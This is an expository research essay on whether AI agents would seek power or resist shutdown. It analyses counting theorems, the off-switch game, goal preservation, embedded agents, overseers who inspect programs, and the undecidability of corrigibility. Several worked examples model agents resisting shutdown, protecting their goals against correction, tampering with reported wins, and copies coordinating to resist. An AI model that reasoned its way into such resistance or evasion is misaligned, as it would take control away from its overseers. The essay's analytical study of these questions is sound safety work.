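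New options give an agent a much stronger reason to keep going if it can combine them. If it can use only one option at a time, and the options' values follow a standard normal distribution, going from one million options to two million raises the best value from about 4.9 to about 5.0 on average. With the switches, doubling the number the agent learns about doubles its expected reward.

### Valuing options that nobody can describe yet

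Inventions create options that earlier decision-makers could not have listed. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. The people who chose it could compare hydropower with imported coal, but they presumably didn't know that wind and solar power could one day generate large amounts of energy. They also didn't consider the country's contribution to climate change, and limiting that contribution is now one of the best reasons for their choice.

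Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement, which divides a known possibility more finely, from expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with all the known ones. The robot's colour camera produces a refinement. An expansion can strengthen the case for staying on. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to two, all with independent random values. Staying on is then better for 2/3 of goals. If inventions add k more outcomes for an agent that stays on, that share rises to (k + 2)/(k + 3), which is 12/13 for ten new outcomes. However, nobody knows k in advance.

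An agent can still choose rationally without knowing what it might discover. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a catch-all consequence, x, meaning "none of the above". If the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it acts as if it assigned probabilities to discovering unknown consequences and a utility u(x) to them. This utility is high if the agent is excited about the unknown and low if it is afraid.

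Their example is a choice between an established drug and a new one that may have unforeseen side effects. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds 75% of the time, fails 15% of the time, and has an unforeseen result 10% of the time. The new drug is better if

0.75 + 0.1 × u(x) > 0.7,

which is true when u(x) is above −0.5. The patient can make this comparison without being able to describe the side effect.

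Discoveries then change the patient's beliefs. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule under which the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. If success was five times as likely as failure before someone discovered a side effect, it is still five times as likely afterwards. The probability of further surprises can fall, as when explorers mapped the Earth and left fewer regions to discover, or rise, as when the discovery of DNA's structure revealed how much more there was to learn.

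This rule doesn't fit every case. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of a possibility can itself provide information. For example, a patient who learns that a drug can cause a particular side effect might also infer that the drug is stronger than they thought. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality puts no general constraint on how people's beliefs change when they unexpectedly become aware of new possibilities.

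Steele and Stefánsson defend a constraint on agents that expect to become more aware. If nothing else will affect such an agent's judgement, its present probabilities should equal the average of those it expects to have later. For example, an agent that expects to consider a technology more dangerous after understanding it better should raise its estimate of the danger now. They suggest a similar principle for preferences.

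This kind of reasoning can favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent can commit to a plan worth 0.6, or wait and keep a known alternative worth 0.5. It thinks there is a 30% chance that waiting will reveal something better than the alternative, by 0.4 on average. Waiting is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62, so the agent should wait.

But an open-ended world also creates hazards, which an agent can't always avoid, even if it acts alone and can ignore new options it doesn't want. If waiting also carries a 5% chance of an unforeseen loss of 0.5, the value of waiting falls to 0.595, and committing becomes better. Counting only the options that might appear would leave out this risk.

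The catch-all helps an agent choose by its own goal, but an observer can't use it to work out how many goals would favour the same choice. Karni and Vierø stress that x may stand for one unknown consequence, many or none. If staying on leads to two known outcomes and x, three-quarters of goals favour staying on when we treat x as a single outcome with its own random value, and 12/13 do when we treat it as ten such outcomes.

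Their model also concerns unforeseen consequences of known actions, but many inventions give an agent new actions. Karni and Vierø left the question of how an agent might anticipate new actions to future work. In their framework, a state specifies what each action would lead to. Two actions with three possible consequences each, including x, give nine states. Adding a third action splits each of these into three, one for each consequence the new action could have, which makes 27.

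### Could another measure replace the count?

Empowerment is a measure of control from research on artificial life. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations. If A is the agent's next n actions and O is what it observes afterwards, its empowerment in state s is

max over probability distributions for A of I(A; O | s),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that O reveals about A. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

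This excludes differences that the agent can't control or observe. Choosing among three lamp colours gives about 1.6 bits to an agent that sees colour, but nothing to one that sees only brightness. A blog that the agent never sees adds nothing. But if the agent can read a complete record of its own actions, its empowerment is at its maximum wherever it keeps running, even inside Ofer's box.

Empowerment is also a poor guide to which abilities help an agent achieve its goals. In Tarsney's incompleteness result, one agent can remove any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each, and another can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5. If the agents observe the outcome, the first has 0.58 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.21. But every agent for which only one outcome is good would prefer the second ability, because it gives that outcome a probability of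 3/5 instead of 1/2.

The inclusion test in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* works better than counting when new options appear. If staying on includes everything that shutdown offers, this remains true no matter how many options the agent later invents, because the agent can ignore them, so we don't need to list the new options. But we still need a probability distribution over goals to show that a random agent is more likely to stay on than to shut down.

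Unforeseen hazards can make the inclusion test fail. Suppose shutdown leads to outcome A for certain, while an agent that stays on and does nothing has a 1% chance of an unforeseen accident. If the agent can't remove this risk, it can't guarantee A by staying on, so an agent that likes A best should shut down.

Turner has suggested that realistic goals score features of the world instead of assigning a separate value to every state. In one of Turner's examples, going left can lead to two final states and going right to three. The states on the left contain only triangles, while those on the right include a circle and a star. The theorem guarantees that at least half of goals favour going right if they value each state separately, and at least two-thirds if they value only the shape.

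Features are the most promising replacement for a list of states, because they can stay the same while new states appear. Suppose a goal gives each of k features a weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The agent can produce one unit of any single feature, or nothing. An invention would let it produce five units instead. Every goal with at least one positive weight favours having the invention, and the rest are indifferent because they favour producing nothing. The share that favours it is therefore

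1 − (1/2)^k,

or 75% for two features and 99.9% for ten. The modeller only has to know what the invention does to the features, not how it works.

The example assumes that the invention is free and helps with every feature. Without a similar match between features and options, the counting argument can fail. Turner describes a world where going left leads to negative coordinates and going right leads to positive ones. Agents that weight every coordinate positively favour the right, and agents that weight every coordinate negatively favour the left. Swapping an agent's weights between coordinates never changes which way it goes.

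A theorem about features would also need to cover agents that learn new concepts. A system that values paperclips may have to decide whether a new kind of plastic fastener counts as one. If its goal starts to depend on a difference between fasteners that didn't matter before, the problem of the coloured lamps returns. The theorem could assume that the goal's features never change, but we would need evidence to know whether that is true of trained systems.

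## Can shutdown and changes of goal be treated as ordinary states?

How a modeller divides up outcomes matters especially for shutdown. The 2021 result on shutdown compares one state with everything else an agent could end up doing, and the proof uses only the facts that shutdown is a single state and that the agent can't leave it. The same proof would show that most goals favour avoiding a state in which the agent stays on a pleasant beach forever.

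### Replacing shutdown with Dreamland

Thorstad uses this to reverse the theorem's conclusion. In the Dreamland Problem, a large network of states replaces the shutdown state. The agent can move between any two states in the network but can never leave it. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so most goals now favour entering Dreamland.

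We can calculate the effect in the eight-state example. Suppose the agent maximises average reward and can stay in any Dreamland state, and all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Number of states in place of shutdown | Share of goals that favour entering them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

If Dreamland has four or more states, the theorem itself guarantees a majority or a tie for any set of rewards, because L1, L2, R1 and R2 can each swap rewards with a different Dreamland state.

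Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily make AI systems harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing one state with a hundred makes little difference to what the agent does, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

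The easy remedy would probably fail because, as Thorstad argues elsewhere in the same paper, an agent acts on its own goal and not on reassignments of it. For example, an agent that wants to grow tomatoes gains nothing from counting sheep, even if there are many ways to count them.

The best reply to the rest of the dilemma is that an agent can value all of Dreamland's states equally without valuing all states equally. People build AI systems to affect the outside world, so the systems' goals plausibly depend on many differences there but few among imaginary sheep. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, while the rooms' outcomes all remain distinct. Even if Dreamland is endless, most goals in the example favour staying out of it as long as two-thirds of them value its states equally and the rest value each state independently.

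This reply preserves the conclusion about shutdown only by assuming something about which differences matter to the agent, an assumption that isn't part of the theorem. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that designers may be more likely to specify some reassignments of a goal than others.

### What death is worth to an agent

The 2021 model gives shutdown a reward, just as it does every other state. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead treats death as the point after which an agent no longer observes or acts. Martin and colleagues study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, and some of its variants. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. For example, if an agent assigns a probability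 of 50% to seeing a red light next, 30% to a green light, and zero to any other observation, it estimates its chance of dying at 20%.

Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent's attitude to death then depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. They prove this for a relative of AIXI that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as it can expect some reward from surviving. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

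Suppose the best life available to the agent yields a reward of 0.8 per step. If we subtract 1 from every reward, that life yields −0.2 per step, and the agent prefers to die. In an ordinary MDP, the subtraction would also lower the reward for shutdown, so the agent would behave as before.

Having more options can restore the incentive to survive, but only if some rewards can be positive. Suppose death has a reward of 0 and an agent can settle in any of n states, whose rewards are independent and uniform between −0.9 and 0.1. The agent prefers death only if all n rewards are negative, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 73% for three states, 12% for 20, and less than 0.01% for 100. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, the agent prefers death however many states there are. The counting argument therefore needs an assumption about how the reward for death compares with the other possible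 rewards.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, because an AI system with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk. Its quickest way to die might be to frighten people into destroying it.

AIXI itself doesn't know its environment in advance, and it grows more and more confident that it will survive, even if the danger is real. Suppose an agent of this kind starts out thinking that no risk of death and a 10% risk at every step are equally likely. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of only about 11%. It can never observe its own death, which would be evidence for that hypothesis. Such an agent might take too few precautions against shutdown. The result applies only to dangers the agent has exposed itself to, so an AIXI that has always kept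 away from a cliff can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

### When being switched off is information

People usually have a reason for switching a machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act without permission, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

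A rational human who knows U lets the robot act only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the most the robot can expect without consulting the human is max(E[U], 0). The difference is an option value of the kind Fisher described, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting without permission is worth 4 on average. Waiting for permission is worth 8 on average, because the human will prevent the bad outcome.

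Waiting helps only because the human's decision depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot should act without permission. In a standard MDP, the agent can't learn more about its reward function, so it can replace its uncertainty with an average without losing anything. A model that treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment therefore leaves out the robot's reason to accept shutdown.

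The human can also make the wrong decision. If this happens with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e in the example, which is better than acting without permission as long as e is below one-third. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if e is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

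For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the incentive to wait is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′(U) is the rate at which this probability rises with U. A correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The term with the minus sign is the robot's expected loss if a random event, such as lightning, triggered the switch. The other term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human's decisions track U more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot believes and whatever mistakes the human tends to make.

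*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the result can fail even with a rational human if neither side sees everything. Suppose a robot wants to install a software update. Only the robot knows whether the update is minor or major, and only the human knows whether there is a backup. All four combinations are equally likely. A minor update is worth 3 with or without a backup, while a major one is worth 4 with a backup and −6 without. If the robot always asks, a human without a backup will refuse, because the update is worth −1.5 on average. The robot therefore serves the human best by installing minor updates without asking and asking only about major ones. If it could reliably tell the human which kind of update it had, it could ask every time and lose nothing.

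Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. An open-ended world probably offers many other sources of information. A robot with access to one might disable its switch, learn U, and decide for itself. In the example with 10 and −20, a robot that could learn U for certain would expect 8, slightly more than it would expect from deferring to a human who makes even a few mistakes. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then often fail to choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss is greater when the robot has more actions available.

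The off-switch game is compatible with the 2021 theorems, because most goals can favour avoiding shutdown even if one goal, doing what the human wants, favours accepting it.

Causal influence diagrams can be used to study such incentives without counting goals. Their arrows show what affects what, and special nodes mark the agent's decisions and its utility. An agent can have an incentive to control its off switch only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the switch and from there to its utility. The off-switch game contains such a path whether the robot has reason to keep the switch or to disable it. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but whether the robot has reason to keep or disable the switch depends on the probabilities and utilities.

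Designers can also try to make an agent indifferent to being switched off, so that the switch doesn't affect its utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work that does this. A causal diagram doesn't need a full list of states, which helps in an open-ended world. But an agent that finds a new tool or takes on a longer task may create a causal path that is missing from the designers' diagram.

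### Why a changed goal is not just another state

Overseers can also leave an AI system running and change its goal. We could try to represent this by adding a state in which the agent has a new goal, with a reward that measures how good that state is according to the present goal. But to predict what happens next, we need to know what the agent will do after the change, when it will choose its actions according to the new goal.

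POWER doesn't take this into account because it assumes that the agent will always do what is best for the goal under consideration. If rewards are independent and between 0 and 1, an agent in R1 that keeps its goal will settle in the better of R1 and R2, for an average of 2/3 per step. If its overseers replace its goal with an unrelated one, it will still settle in R1 or R2, but the result is worth only 1/2 on average by the original goal, the same as shutdown. If the new goal is the opposite of the old one, the later agent will choose the state that is worse by the original goal, worth 1/3 on average, so the original agent would usually rather shut down. The room's states and moves are the same in all three cases.

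For an agent that judges everything by its present goal, keeping that goal is at least as good as changing it, other things equal. The agent can do whatever its changed successor would have done, and it may find something better. This holds for every goal, so we don't need to count how many goals it holds for. Other things are not equal if people respond to the goal itself, for example by making deals only with an agent that changes its goal.

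### Three ways to judge a future with a different goal

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual informal argument that a system fixated on maximising its utility function would never knowingly change that function, because it would then stop maximising the original one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

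They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it would average 0.6 per step if it kept playing seriously, but only 0.1 by its original utility function if it made the change, because it would stop caring about chess.

| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
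|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it will have by then | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. It might then care only about surviving to enjoy its high scores, though Everitt and colleagues note that it might instead become indifferent to shutdown. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent protects its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version it creates of itself will also act optimally by the original goal, at least in the situations that arise.

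*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent won't change its goal if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later removed that condition. Their theorem also allows the next observation to depend on the agent's entire history, so it doesn't require the fixed transition rules of the 2021 theorems. In this respect, the case for keeping the same goal is more general than the case for avoiding shutdown.

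Everitt and colleagues observe that agents are typically ignorant if they are built on the assumption, as in the 2021 model, that their actions can never affect themselves. Such an agent would have no particular reason to protect its goal in a world where its actions could alter its own program.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows how each modification would affect it, and it covers only changes the agent makes to itself. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The chess player would keep its goal of winning but might still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

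A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. If it learns its values by gradually changing its utility function, it will want to stop the learning to keep its current values. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem because its goal never changes. It always wants what is best for the human, and being switched off changes only its beliefs about what that is.

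### The timing problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes people as instrumentally rational to the extent that they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that this kind of rationality doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning its goal.

A critic simplified one of Southan, Ward and Semler's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and does no painting on the second day. She worked towards the goal while she had it, and by the second day she no longer had it, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she was never instrumentally irrational.

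The critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew she would get one only if she kept that goal.

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a sceptical reader brought up Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The reader objected that, judged by the goal she abandoned, she has failed once. Southan replied that she has not failed, because the goal was no longer hers on Tuesday, but conceded that cake wasn't the best example.

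Some readers took this to mean that an agent judges each moment by the goal it has at that moment. Such an agent would want to switch to very easy goals at once, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does. Southan rejected this interpretation, saying that abandoning a goal doesn't frustrate anything, though it may not satisfy anything either. On this view, Ronya has no failures whether she keeps or drops her goal, so she may do either.

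This works better for Ronya than for Marian. If a goal only forbids certain failures, abandoning it leaves nothing to fail at. But Marian wants to bring something about, and if we count successes as well as failures, keeping her goal leads to one success and abandoning it to none. An agent that maximises expected utility counts both, using its present utility function for the whole future. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers agents of this kind, so the timing problem doesn't refute it. The problem does weaken the informal claim that any rational agent must protect its goal, because an agent can be rational in the weaker sense of adopting suitable means to its ends without evaluating the future this way.

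Southan accepted that an agent might keep its goal for other reasons. Readers compared AI systems to Gandhi, who would presumably refuse any change that made him willing to murder. Southan replied that a person may have moral reasons for keeping a goal, or may be happier with it, but that Bostrom's thesis is also meant to cover agents without morality or well-being.

One reader then argued that developers will probably build systems that protect their own values anyway, because humans roughly do this, current AI systems seem to as well, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it covers fewer systems than Omohundro and Bostrom's thesis, which is meant to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything that exists today.

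## Do the theorems fit an agent that is itself part of its world?

Because an MDP separates the agent from its environment, events can't alter the agent's program, and the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Two different programs that take the same action in the same state therefore get the same response.

This separation fails for Emmy, an agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe as part of her own world. She is smaller than that world, is made of parts that can be changed, has no fixed input and output channels, and must reason about herself.

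The agent's size matters because POWER is defined using the best value that any policy could attain, and in a large world the best policy may be too big for the agent's hardware to run. This is probably the mildest of the four problems, since Turner and Tadepalli's results already cover many agents that fall short of the best policy.

An agent that reasons about itself faces a stranger problem, because to choose the best action it must know what the other actions would have led to. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that knows its own program and can take $5 or $10. It takes the $10 by default, but first it searches for a proof that taking $5 would give it $5 and taking $10 would give it nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is then true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.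 By Löb's theorem, this circular reasoning is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists, so an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5.

People don't make this mistake, and a capable AI system presumably wouldn't either. But nobody has a general theory of how an agent inside its world should evaluate actions it won't take, and the power-seeking theorems assume the agent evaluates them perfectly.

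### An overseer who reads the program

The theorems also fail in a much more ordinary situation, in which someone inspects the agent's program and responds to what they find.

Suppose an overseer can give an AI system access to computers worth 10 to the system. The overseer plans to shut the system down later, which will reduce its payoff by 4, and grants access only to programs that would accept the shutdown. A program without access gets a payoff of 1.

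| Program | Access | Response to shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept shutdown | Granted, worth 10 | Accepts, at a cost of 4 | 6 |
| Would resist shutdown | Refused | Never has access to defend | 1 |

When shutdown is due, a system with access would do better to resist, since it would keep all 10. In an MDP that includes access as a state and shutdown as a later choice, the optimal policy is therefore to get access and then resist. But no program can carry out this policy, because the overseer refuses access to every program that would resist.

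The overseer doesn't have to be infallible. If inspection catches a resisting program with probability d, the program's expected value is 10 − 9d, so accepting shutdown is better whenever d is above about 44%. If the overseer also wrongly refuses one in ten programs that would accept shutdown, d has to be above 50%.

A modeller could repair the MDP by making the choice of program the first action and letting the program run unchanged afterwards. This can change the share of goals for which accepting shutdown is best. Suppose a system with access can bring about any one of nine outcomes before it accepts shutdown, or any one of nine others if it resists, while a system without access can bring about any one of three. All 21 outcomes have independent random values. Without inspection, accepting shutdown is best for 43% of goals (9 in 21). Perfect inspection makes the nine outcomes of resisting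 unavailable, so accepting is best for 75% (9 in 12).

In this example, most goals still favour getting access to the resources, so Bostrom's thesis holds for resource acquisition. It doesn't hold for self-preservation, because agents give up their survival in exchange for the resources.

The swap argument can work on whole programs in this way as long as the overseer responds only to what a program would do. It is harder to apply when the overseer reads the goal itself. If the overseer refuses access to every system that values a certain outcome, swapping the rewards of two outcomes may also change which outcomes the system can reach. The theorems swap rewards within a fixed environment, but here the swap can change the environment too.

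### Learning when outcomes depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study models that can represent such an overseer. They replace the transition function T(s, a) with T(s, a, π), where π is the agent's policy, and let rewards depend on the policy too. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is known to be careful. Other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it, so careful driving takes longer than it would if nobody knew the car's policy.

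The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a philosophy puzzle. In one version, an opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. Another box always contains 5. Whatever p is, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking only the opaque one. But a policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy always takes only the opaque box and gets 10.

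Many learning algorithms would not find this policy. They estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, an agent with the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes and gets 5.

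The same thing can happen with the overseer. Suppose the overseer samples the system's decisions, estimates the probability c that it would accept shutdown, and grants access with that probability. The average payoff is

1 + 9c − 4c²,

which rises from 1 when the system always resists to 6 when it always accepts. But each time the system has access, it finds that resisting pays 10 and accepting pays 6. If it keeps trying both, it can't settle on accepting. If it settles at all, it settles on resisting and gets 1. The single-agent theorems are then right that the trained system will resist, but wrong that resisting is the best it can do.

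Demski and Garrabrant explain why exploration misleads a learner here. In their example, an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer doesn't predict it, so stealing looks profitable, even though the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled habit of it. But a learner that never tries resisting shutdown could go on accepting it, because it would never discover the 10.

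In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds agents for Newcomb-type problems, but so far only for those with a single state.

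Bell and colleagues think that most real situations depend only partly on the policy. Most of what happens around a self-driving car, for example, follows from its movements, whatever program produced them. The ordinary theorems may be a fair approximation in such cases, but probably not in the case of shutdown, because whether an AI system would accept shutdown is among the first things an overseer would want to know before giving the system more power.

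### Choosing the bits in a block of memory

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the boundary between agent and environment. They start with a world and a block of memory inside it, and ask which initial contents of the block would lead to the best expected future. The environment then runs the program those bits encode, and can read, rewrite or erase it.

Let h be the history of the block so far and m its next contents. The value of a history is

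V(h) = Σ P(m | h) × [ γₜ u(hm) + V(hm) ],

where the sum runs over all possible contents m, hm is the history with m added, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight on step t. The formula contains no actions or observations. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment can read the agent's code, no program can match every other program in all environments. For any program, some environment gives that program a reward of 0 forever and gives all others a reward of 1. The overseer with the computers is a milder case of this.

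They do not ask whether most utility functions favour survival or power. In their example of a surviving agent, a pattern in a grid of cells must protect its "heart" from moving debris. The utility function directly rewards an intact heart, so survival is the agent's final goal.

The result of applying the counting argument to their framework depends heavily on which goals are counted. Suppose that, in a world without chance, a block of ten bits can hold 1,024 programs, 900 of which crash immediately. If a goal gives every history of the block an independent random value, each program is equally likely to be best, so about 88% of goals favour one that crashes. Now suppose that goals score only what happens outside the block, that all 900 crashes leave the outside world the same, and that each of the other 124 programs changes it in a different way. Then 124 goals in 125 favour a program that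 runs. Most goals favour survival in this second case only because they ignore the agent's own bits.

Survival is also hard to define in this framework. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may quickly blur or disappear. The best initial program might copy itself elsewhere and leave the original block empty.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who stands outside the world and chooses the program. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau had replied to similar complaints that if a realistic framework is hard to use, the difficulty comes from the real world. Orseau also said that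 the usual separation between an agent and its world is safe when we can treat the agent's brain as unbreakable, ageless and closed to outside influence, and added that an AI system's source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain.

Assuming a designer outside the world may be less of a problem for a power-seeking theorem than Demski and Garrabrant suggest. Such a theorem is an observer's claim about which programs serve which goals, so the observer can legitimately compare programs from outside. It would not show that an agent inside the world could find the best program or would want to become it.

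### Agents that predict themselves

Another approach keeps actions and observations but has the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. The obvious way is to give AIXI one set of beliefs about both. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the resulting agent can fail even in an environment where each observation repeats its last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct observations falls towards zero. However, an adversary has to choose these actions, and the agent might never choose them itself. A standard correction to its probabilities also removes the failure in deterministic environments.

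Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea much further, with an agent that has beliefs about whole universes, including its own behavior in them. The agent treats its choice of action as evidence about which universe it is in, and chooses the action that leads it to expect the best outcome. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions become accurate even when other agents are learning.

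This condition is hard to meet because each agent's beliefs must allow for other agents with beliefs about it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists. They also prove that if agents meet the condition, they approach a kind of equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

None of their main results concerns power, and similarity between agents could either discourage or encourage seeking it. With the earlier payoffs for the game of chicken, each agent gets 3 if both hold back and nothing if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose an agent believes that another copy of its model will make the same choice as it does with probability s. Its expected payoff is 1 + 2s for holding back and 4 − 4s for going ahead, so it holds back if s is above 1/2.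 Now suppose that two copies would each gain 3 by resisting shutdown together, while a copy that resists alone loses 1 and a copy that accepts shutdown gets nothing. The expected payoff for resisting is then 4s − 1, so resisting is better than accepting shutdown if s is above 1/4.

An agent's beliefs can also override its goals in determining what it does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. For example, an agent that always accepts shutdown might be 99% sure that resisting would mean it lives in a universe with no reward. It never resists, so it never finds out whether that belief is true. Other beliefs would lock it into always resisting. A power-seeking theorem for such agents would therefore have to restrict their beliefs as well as count their goals.

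Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, come closest to a claim about power in this line of research. They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and argue that it will seek states that give it more control, even without an immediate gain in reward. Their measure, variational empowerment, equals the agent's actual empowerment minus the gap between its predicted behaviour and the best behaviour, so it rises as the agent learns and the gap shrinks.

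This doesn't show that the agent will move to where it has more control. If one room offers 1 bit of empowerment and another offers 3, closing the gap raises the quantity to 1 in the first room and 3 in the second, but gives the agent no reason to change rooms. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Self-AIXI isn't really an embedded agent, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

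### What an overseer can verify

The overseer's offer works only if inspection can reveal what a program will do later. A program might accept shutdown today but rewrite itself after it gets access, or an attacker might rewrite it. An agent is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

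The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, we can build an agent that only runs P until P stops, and then does something forbidden. The agent misbehaves if and only if P stops, so a method that could determine, for every agent, whether it will misbehave could also solve the halting problem.

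*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends the point to tools. An agent inherits the halting problem of the programs it uses, so for some tools no algorithm can decide which inputs would lead the agent to run something dangerous.

These results rule out a test that works for every agent, but not proofs about particular ones. An overseer can easily verify a short program that always obeys the off switch and can't modify itself. Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible if the overseer looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. This check doesn't cover anything the agent does later, and testing by sampling can miss rare failures. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100,000, a thousand test runs have about a 1% chance of catching the failure.

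An overseer can also refuse access to every program that it can't verify. This turns away some programs that would have accepted shutdown, but it lets in no program that would resist it. A program simple enough to verify still gets 6 for accepting shutdown, while a program too complicated to verify gets 1 whatever it would have done.

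## What AI agents acting in open settings have done

Today's leading AI models are far too complicated to verify in this way, so overseers mostly learn what a model will do by testing it. In several tests since 2025, a model had access to a computer and chose how to carry out a task. These settings are much closer to an open world than the mathematical models used in the theorems.

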